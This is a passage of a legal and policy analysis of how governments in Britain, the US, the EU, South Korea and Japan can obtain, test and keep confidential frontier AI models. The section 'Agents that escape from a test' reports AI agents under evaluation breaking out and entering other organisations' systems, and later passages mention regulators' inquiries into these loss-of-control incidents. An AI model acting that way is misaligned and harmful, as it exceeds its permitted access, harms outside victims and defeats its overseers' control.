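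Companies' information has been fairly well protected in other cases. A requester asked the business department about a minister's meetings with Anduril, an American defence firm. The ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025) backed the department on confidence and commercial interests but upheld the complaint about section 35. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner let the science department withhold records of meetings about an £8 billion investment by Amazon. A complaint can still lead to disclosure when the requester loses. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records that, during the Commissioner's investigation, the same department released some information it had first withheld on national security grounds.

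Departments have had less success in hiding their own use of AI. The work and pensions department refused to release information about its AI tools because it planned to publish it later, and the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025) rejected that reason. The tax authority, HMRC, would not confirm whether it held information about using generative AI in its checks on research tax relief. The Commissioner supported HMRC, but the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) overturned the decision. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal found that the harm HMRC feared was speculative, and gave weight to taxpayers' loss of trust after they received odd letters with American spellings. HMRC could still confirm that it held the information and then claim another exemption.

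This is a small sample, and First-tier decisions do not bind later tribunals. But it suggests that a developer's documents would be fairly safe from disclosure, while AISI would have more trouble defending blanket secrecy about its own methods.

### The American exemption after Argus Leader

The US Freedom of Information Act gives companies more protection. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person". For decades, most courts asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), where a South Dakota newspaper sought data on how much each store received from food stamps.

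The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether that promise is always necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's business. A developer's unreleased evaluations would easily pass the majority's test if CAISI had promised to keep them private.

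Congress has restored part of the old test. Under a 2016 amendment, which did not apply to the newspaper's earlier request, an agency that withholds a record must reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court applied this requirement to Exemption 4 and held that the relevant harm is to the company's commercial or financial interests. The court found that the drug maker in that case had shown such harm was foreseeable.

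Like section 41 in Britain, Exemption 4 does not generally cover findings that officials produce themselves. An American federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime, so officials have a personal reason to be careful with what companies give them. Britain has no equivalent general offence, though some regulators' statutes create similar ones.

A lawsuit over the White House's secret framework for reviewing new models is now testing the exemptions in American freedom of information law. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the government is deciding who can get access to new models without authority from Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*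 that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework's publication. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. One is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government claimed Exemption 4 for these messages, saying it had derived the names from the companies' confidential customer lists.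 It also cited national security and a law on sharing cybersecurity information.

A customer list fits the *Argus Leader* test well. A message recording which customers the government approved is less clearly information "obtained" from a company, since the government made that decision itself. No court had ruled on these claims by early November. The case matters to Britain because it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The messages might show whether AISI was ever a trusted partner.

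### European access rules and Article 78

EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, under a 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, even if the public has an interest in seeing the documents. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

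Companies have sometimes failed to keep whole documents confidential. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. The EU's Court of Justice held that no general presumption of confidentiality applied to such reports, and that the company had not shown specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it. A safety evaluation of an AI model is similar in some ways, since a company supplies both so that officials can judge a product. But the court has accepted general presumptions for the files of several kinds of investigation, including competition cases, and the Commission would probably ask for one for AI safety evaluations.

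Article 78 of the AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality for the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert hired by the AI Office to test a model. They must protect trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections and national security. The duty has an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for example when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

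The article also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must secure this data properly and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer could use the necessity requirement to resist handing over a full copy of its weights if remote access would be enough for the assessment.

The European Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where this is necessary and an arrangement with the regulator's country guarantees adequate confidentiality. If the AI Office found something alarming in an American developer's files, it could not send them to AISI unless both conditions were met. Article 78 preserves authorities' duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could still warn people of the danger without releasing the underlying documents.

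The duty in Article 78 applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so it does not obviously displace the 2001 regulation. The Commission would most likely cite Article 78 as evidence that the documents are sensitive, and still have to justify its refusal to release them under the 2001 regulation.

### Whether disclosure law deters developers

Officials fear that companies will share less if they cannot trust the government to keep their secrets. This is a serious concern for AISI because companies give it access voluntarily. One forced release of a company's design details might lead several companies to withdraw access at once. In 2022 Parliament acted on a milder concern when it left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new funder of risky science, outside the Freedom of Information Act, after ministers said that handling requests would slow the agency down.

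There is little evidence, however, that the Act has deterred AI developers. No developer is publicly known to have refused AISI access because of it, and no request is known to have forced AISI to release a company's secret. The Act had been in force for two decades when Google DeepMind promised AISI three years of priority access. The interruption in September 2026 came after pressure from the White House. Companies could have worries they never mention, but the exemptions already cover the documents they would worry about most.

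Secrecy can make government testing seem more reassuring than it is. When a developer announces that AISI tested its model, customers and MPs may take this as a sign of safety, although the testers may have had only a few days with an early version. If the company could also edit the findings, the announcement is even weaker evidence of safety. In the United States, a month before the joint report on Kimi K3 came out, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

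AISI could reduce this problem without revealing anything a rival could use by publishing, for each test, the version it examined, the dates, the kind of access it had and whether the developer had a right to change the text. The National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see departments' documents, could check the quality of the confidential work. The problem would also ease over time, because officials judge commercial harm as it stands when they answer a request, and a model's scores have little commercial value once competitors have overtaken it. Working attacks may have to stay secret for longer, since a weakness in one model often remains in the next.

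## The EU AI Office's binding powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make developers open their models to testing, and to fine developers that refuse. It acts through the EU AI Office, a part of the Commission with no separate legal existence. The Office can in principle use this power against OpenAI in San Francisco as well as Mistral in Paris. But it has to meet certain conditions, and lawyers disagree about whether it can examine a model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

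### Why the Act covers companies abroad

The AI Act legally regulates the EU's own market, so a developer's duties depend on whether it supplies that market, wherever it is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies "in a third country". A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. A Californian developer that sells API access to a bank in Frankfurt has duties under the Act, and a Chinese developer that offers Europeans its weights as a free download probably does too.

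The Act calls such a company a "provider". Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

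Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative has to check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years, give it to the AI Office on request and cooperate with the Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

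### Who can start an inquiry

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national regulator that is worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act, so developers do not face 27 separate investigations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with European privacy law, where national authorities share the work and enforcement has been slow and uneven.

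Under Article 89, the Office monitors whether providers comply. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Article 90 lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office may then investigate but doesn't have to. The European Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

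The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider is already required to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers can answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

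The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends the request, asks for access to a model, or asks for corrective measures. The dialogue is always optional, so a company can't block an order by arguing that the Office should have talked to it first.

### Ordering access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The Office may check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can act without an alert. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement.

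The compliance ground therefore requires the Office to ask questions before it tests. The systemic-risk ground is looser and would cover most of what AISI tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the Office still needs a risk to investigate, and the Act doesn't create a routine inspection that every model must pass.

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, spelled out what an order can cover:

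- use of the model through an API
- the company's internal access, up to everything its own employees have
- source code and model weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

These more detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also address some problems that voluntary testers have to negotiate. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the company must not impose constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off its logs as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential, which would protect the test questions.

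A developer could argue that the Commission read the Act too broadly when it added weights to the list, but the phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers them. The access must still be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer has another ground besides Article 78 for offering API access instead. The Commission could compromise by having its testers work with the weights on the developer's servers.

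The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either directly from the scientific panel or through an open call or procurement procedure. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could make appointments difficult, because experienced evaluators often work for developers, and Christoph says few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. The company under evaluation can object to an expert's lack of independence, but it can't veto the appointment.

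### Corrective measures

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such a finding, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate.

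A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Suppose the Office found that a model's safeguards against bioweapon questions were weak in Polish. The developer might promise to fix the filters within a month and let an outside evaluator check them. This would probably protect Europeans sooner than a fine the developer contests in court for years.

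The July regulation adds interim measures, which let the Commission order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act. No court has decided whether this power is valid. A provider might challenge it because implementing rules are supposed to fill in a law's details, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission would probably answer that it is only using its existing Article 93 power to restrict a model, but sooner.

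### The company's rights of defence

Article 94 applies safeguards from EU product safety law. The authority must give reasons for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, although in an emergency it can act before hearing from the company.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but may not show the confidential parts to the company. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to ten years plus any time spent in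 court.

A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it, so a developer disputing an access order might have to let the testers in before the court rules. An obvious argument would be that the order is disproportionate, supported by Article 78's limit to strictly necessary data. The judges have wider powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

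### What refusal could cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving false information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the official text as it stood in late July has no such tier. For our company with €20 billion in turnover, Christoph's figure would understate the maximum fine for refusing a test by at least €400 million. Even the correct maximum is less than the Online Safety Act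 allows in Britain, where 10% of the same turnover would be €2 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider had made. A first refusal that ended within weeks would probably draw a fine well below the maximum.

The Commission's power to keep increasing the penalty while a company refuses access is less clear. Article 101's main sentence authorises fines, but the article mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow with each day of delay, only in the passage on how to set the amount. If the article doesn't authorise these daily penalties, the Commission would have to start new proceedings against a company that paid its fine and still refused access.

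Collecting a fine is straightforward if the provider has assets in the EU. The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through national courts, so officials could pursue a bank account in Ireland under Irish procedure. They might also be able to claim money that European customers owe the provider. The large American developers have offices and paying customers in Europe, so they would find it difficult to avoid paying.

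If a company has no assets in the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court's help to collect a fine. The American judge in the 4chan case hinted that US courts may not enforce foreign penalties, and enforcement in a Chinese court would be at least as uncertain. The company's authorised representative wouldn't have to pay instead, because only the provider is liable under Article 101.

The Commission could instead tell the company to withdraw its model from Europe. This would hurt a company that sells subscriptions, but it would have much less effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Articles 88 to 94 don't let the Commission order internet providers to block a model. They also don't let it search a developer's offices, as it can in competition cases. A developer with no money in Europe and no wish to sell there could ignore the Office with few consequences.

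### Can the Commission test a model before release?

No article of the AI Act requires a developer to submit a model for testing before launch or to wait for the Commission's approval. When the powers took effect, however, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reported that the Commission could "demand to evaluate models before regional release", and other press accounts gave a similar impression.

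The Act makes it doubtful that the Commission can require a test before a developer places a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, and the definition of "provider" also depends on placing a model on the market. If a Californian company uses a new model only in its own laboratory, or releases it only in the United States, the natural reading is that the company has not yet become the provider of that model.

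The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This supports the broader reading, because it would be odd for the Act to require early notice of a model and then leave the Commission unable to ask about it.

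A duty to notify does not oblige a firm to open its model to testers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is structured like a product law. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is more confident about the Office's powers, but even he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models already on the EU market.

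The Commission has a better argument for examining a model before its release when the developer already sells an earlier version in Europe. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. On that view, the model is already on the market, and the Office can examine the next version before it is released. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Office could demand access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model. But the guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, and a developer could avoid the argument by training its next model from scratch.

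The press claim is probably right for some new versions of existing models but doubtful for entirely new ones. A developer that disliked the demand could also postpone its European launch.

### Agents that escape from a test

The dispute gained practical importance in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that developers were testing got into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Because the developers were testing the models, they could rely on Article 2(8), even though the tests had victims outside their own companies.

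The exclusion for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test connected to the live internet counts as such testing. A developer would reply that the phrase means planned trials outside the laboratory, such as trials of a recruitment tool in an office, and that nobody planned for the agent to escape. The developer's reading fits the definition better, but a court might be reluctant to accept it because a company with poor containment would then fall outside the Act because its test went wrong.

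*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have raised the research exclusion against the Commission's inquiries into these incidents. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the Commission could say it is checking how the provider manages the risks of a marketed product. It would find an inquiry into an unreleased prototype much harder to justify.

The Commission seems to think that companies must report some accidents during testing. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. The Commission's power to fine began only in August, so it probably couldn't fine OpenAI for missing the deadline unless it treated the missing report as a continuing breach.

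### The first months of enforcement

The Office wants to persuade companies before it orders them to act. For a year before August 2026, it held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient. It expected to intensify the dialogues after August. Developers may be more candid in a dialogue than in a formal reply, and the dialogues give the Commission a way to avoid open conflict when the US president is threatening tariffs over its fines.

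The Office nevertheless used its formal powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that it had sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name them. She said the Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models
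- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with those evaluators' advice
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine.

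Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents about the escaped agents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, where Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to developers around the world. Five days later, in a speech in Dublin, she confirmed that the Office had started enforcing the rules, again without naming the companies.

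These requests could lead to testing. If the companies' answers are also insufficient, the Office will have met the main condition for evaluating their models on compliance grounds. As far as is publicly known, by mid-October the Office had not ordered access to any model or fined anyone. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step but wrote that they "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

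### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. This code is separate from the newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which Help Net Security says more than 180 organisations had signed by early August 2026.

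Meta and other companies that have not signed the voluntary Code must still obey the Act, and the Office can still demand access to their models. According to Christoph, the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and that other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

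Signing gives the Office more specific promises to check. In the safety chapter, developers commit to using independent outside evaluators in many cases, reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Office examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept these promises. He also thought the Office should say what it could require after a model escapes, such as cutting the model off from the internet until the developer fixes the problem. This might achieve more than withdrawing the model, since a company can respond to a withdrawal by saying it has moved on to a newer one.

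### Staff and testing capacity

The Office has far more legal power than AISI but may be less able to test. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament how many of its staff worked on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported the answer as 40 of the 140 staff working on AI safety. Those 40 also have to run the dialogues, read the developers' reports and prepare cases that could survive in court. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the Office.

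Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced for its task. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. He also expected the 2026 amendments to the Act to give the Office more products to supervise. Outside experts can do some of the work, but Office staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results justify an order.

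The Office has not published test results comparable to AISI's. If it met the conditions, it could already order a company to provide employee-level access, but it might struggle to use that access well.

### The EU, AISI and Claude Mythos Preview

The Commission did not get access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic announced in April that the model had far-reaching hacking abilities, and gave it only to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix their software first. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had been seeking access for weeks. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office.

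IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". The Act does not justify that much confidence, because if Anthropic had supplied Mythos Preview to nobody in the EU, it could have argued that the model was never on the EU market.

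Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA join its programme for selected organisations, Project Glasswing. Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed only that it had held several productive meetings about possible future access. The American export directive followed on 12 June. The EU seems to have lost only an offer at that point, though some accounts say it lost access. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quoted the Commission as saying on 1 July that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access".

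ENISA got access to a Mythos model in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that it was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier. By then Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing the model and had gained access after negotiations. The AI Office's new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but nobody has reported that the Office used them to get the model.

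AISI had much more success than the Commission in getting access to Mythos Preview, although it had no power to demand it. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, a press report from June, describes the British government as the only known body outside the United States with access, and says AISI tested the model before its rollout. AISI already had a working relationship with Anthropic and had done similar tests before. The Commission was asking for access to an unusually dangerous model before its enforcement powers had begun, and it had less testing experience to offer in return.

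In September, AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 and had no law to invoke. The AI Office at least had a legal argument for demanding the model, if Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 in Europe. But an EU order would not have cancelled an American export ban like the one in June. Faced with both, Anthropic would have had to break one government's law or withdraw the model from Europe.

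## South Korea, Japan and Canada: domestic law and trade-agreement limits

Of these three countries, only South Korea has passed a law that puts binding safety duties on foreign developers of frontier models, and its maximum fine is about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and Canada's bill lapsed before Parliament passed it. Japan and Canada have also promised, in trade agreements with the United States, not to demand source code from American companies as a condition of selling software. A developer could cite those promises against a testing law, though they probably restrict testing less than they seem to.

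### Whom the Korean Act covers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 4, it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests that this may reach further than the EU's AI Act, because a company might be covered without placing anything on the Korean market. Like any law based on effects, it is harder to apply to a model that a foreign developer has not yet released.

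The duties that matter most for frontier models are in Article 32, which Park (2026) translates literally in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The company does the assessing itself, and Article 32 does not require it to let anyone else test the system.

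*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, lists three conditions a system must meet before these duties apply. Its training must have taken at least 10^26 computational operations, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

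When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the 10^26 threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 was at about five times that figure and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at nearly four times, though Park calls such numbers speculative. In practice, the law therefore imposed its strictest safety duties only on foreign companies. Park thinks the government should reconsider the threshold because it ignores the computing models do while answering a question, which now gives them much of their ability. A developer that trained a very capable model with less computing would have no duties to the minister under Article 32.

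The reports also come too late to serve as a check before release, because a developer could meet every deadline without telling the South Korean government anything until after launch. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under which a company would report within three months of confirmation that its system is covered, within one month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident, with further reports every year.

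### The local representative

Under Article 36, a foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it is large enough. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the US Commerce Department for exporters, lists the thresholds. Any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
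- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

The duty to appoint a local representative can also apply to a company that the ministry has already fined for disobeying an order. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies when the ministry presented its draft rules in September 2025. OpenAI has since built up a subsidiary in Seoul, so it may argue that it has a Korean office and doesn't need a representative. The outcome could depend on whether the ministry treats the subsidiary's office as the American parent's own.

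The representative submits the company's safety results, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the company's safety measures. Like its European counterpart, it is unlikely to have the model.

### Investigations and fines

According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), Article 40 lets the science ministry investigate if it discovers or suspects a breach of the safety duties, or receives a complaint. Officials can visit the company's premises, examine its records and make it hand over relevant data. BSA, a trade association that has represented Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025) to get a court's permission before inspecting a company, and to protect representatives from liability.

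The ministry could use Article 40 to ask for a developer's own test results and accident logs. It would have a weaker case for demanding to test the model, because the Act has nothing like the EU's detailed list of access rights. Officials might argue that weights are "data", but a foreign developer's sales office in Seoul would be unlikely to hold them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than the £30,000 Ofcom fined a pornography provider for ignoring an information request. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order made after an investigation. Failing to assess a model's risks is not on the list, so the ministry would have to investigate, order the company to comply and wait for it to disobey before imposing a fine.

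An order to suspend a service could cost a company much more than the fine. But if the company kept operating from abroad, the ministry's penalty under the Act would again be 30 million won. The ministry probably has leverage mainly because a large company with Korean customers, staff and business partners doesn't want to be seen defying the government.

Korean authorities can be tougher under other laws. The privacy regulator took a tougher line in February 2025, when new downloads of DeepSeek's app were suspended over data protection concerns.

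### A year without punishment

The ministry is mostly not using these powers for now. It announced a grace period of at least one year, which according to Shin & Kim covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Refusing to let officials test a model would fall far short of that level of harm.

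The period will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Officials said they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government has neutralised its own law, and quotes ministry documents that sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Industry sees the law more favourably. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had praised the Korean approach as an example for other countries.

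American companies had some influence on this outcome. In 2025 BSA asked the government not to require outside certification or verification, and Park writes that Seoul considered such views carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology. The Act provides only for state support of certification. Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the official English version (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

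안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Its sponsors say the present law lacks separate safety controls for such models. If the bill passed, it would give Seoul a better basis for testing, depending on what "manage" includes.

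The South Korean government also worries about losing access to American models. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of the president's AI council, warned that export controls like those on Mythos 5 could return at any time, and used this to argue for Korean frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). This worry gives the government a reason not to push American developers too hard.

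If a Californian developer refused to let the Korean AI Safety Institute test its next model, the minister would have no clear power to require the test. The institute has a statutory basis in the Act, unlike AISI in London, but Article 32 requires the developer to report to the minister, not to give the institute access to its model. The minister can demand those reports if the model meets all three conditions. After the grace period, the minister can investigate suspected breaches, order improvements and fine the developer about $20,000 for disobeying.

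### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Park describes the Act's approach as "soft law", meaning it works through guidance and cooperation instead of penalties.

The Act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy. It also directs the government to study cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to use the findings to give companies guidance, advice and information. It sets no fine for companies that ignore the advice or refuse to help with the studies. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials from treating anyone unfavourably for declining to follow guidance.

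The guidance can still be useful. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from producing material that infringed the copyright in Japanese anime and games. In January 2026 it asked X to deal with sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, and began looking into the matter. Large companies have reason to respond to such requests from a government whose goodwill they want, especially if the alternative is a stricter law. In both cases, though, the public could already see the harm. Public pressure is harder to build over a possible danger in a model that nobody outside the company has used.

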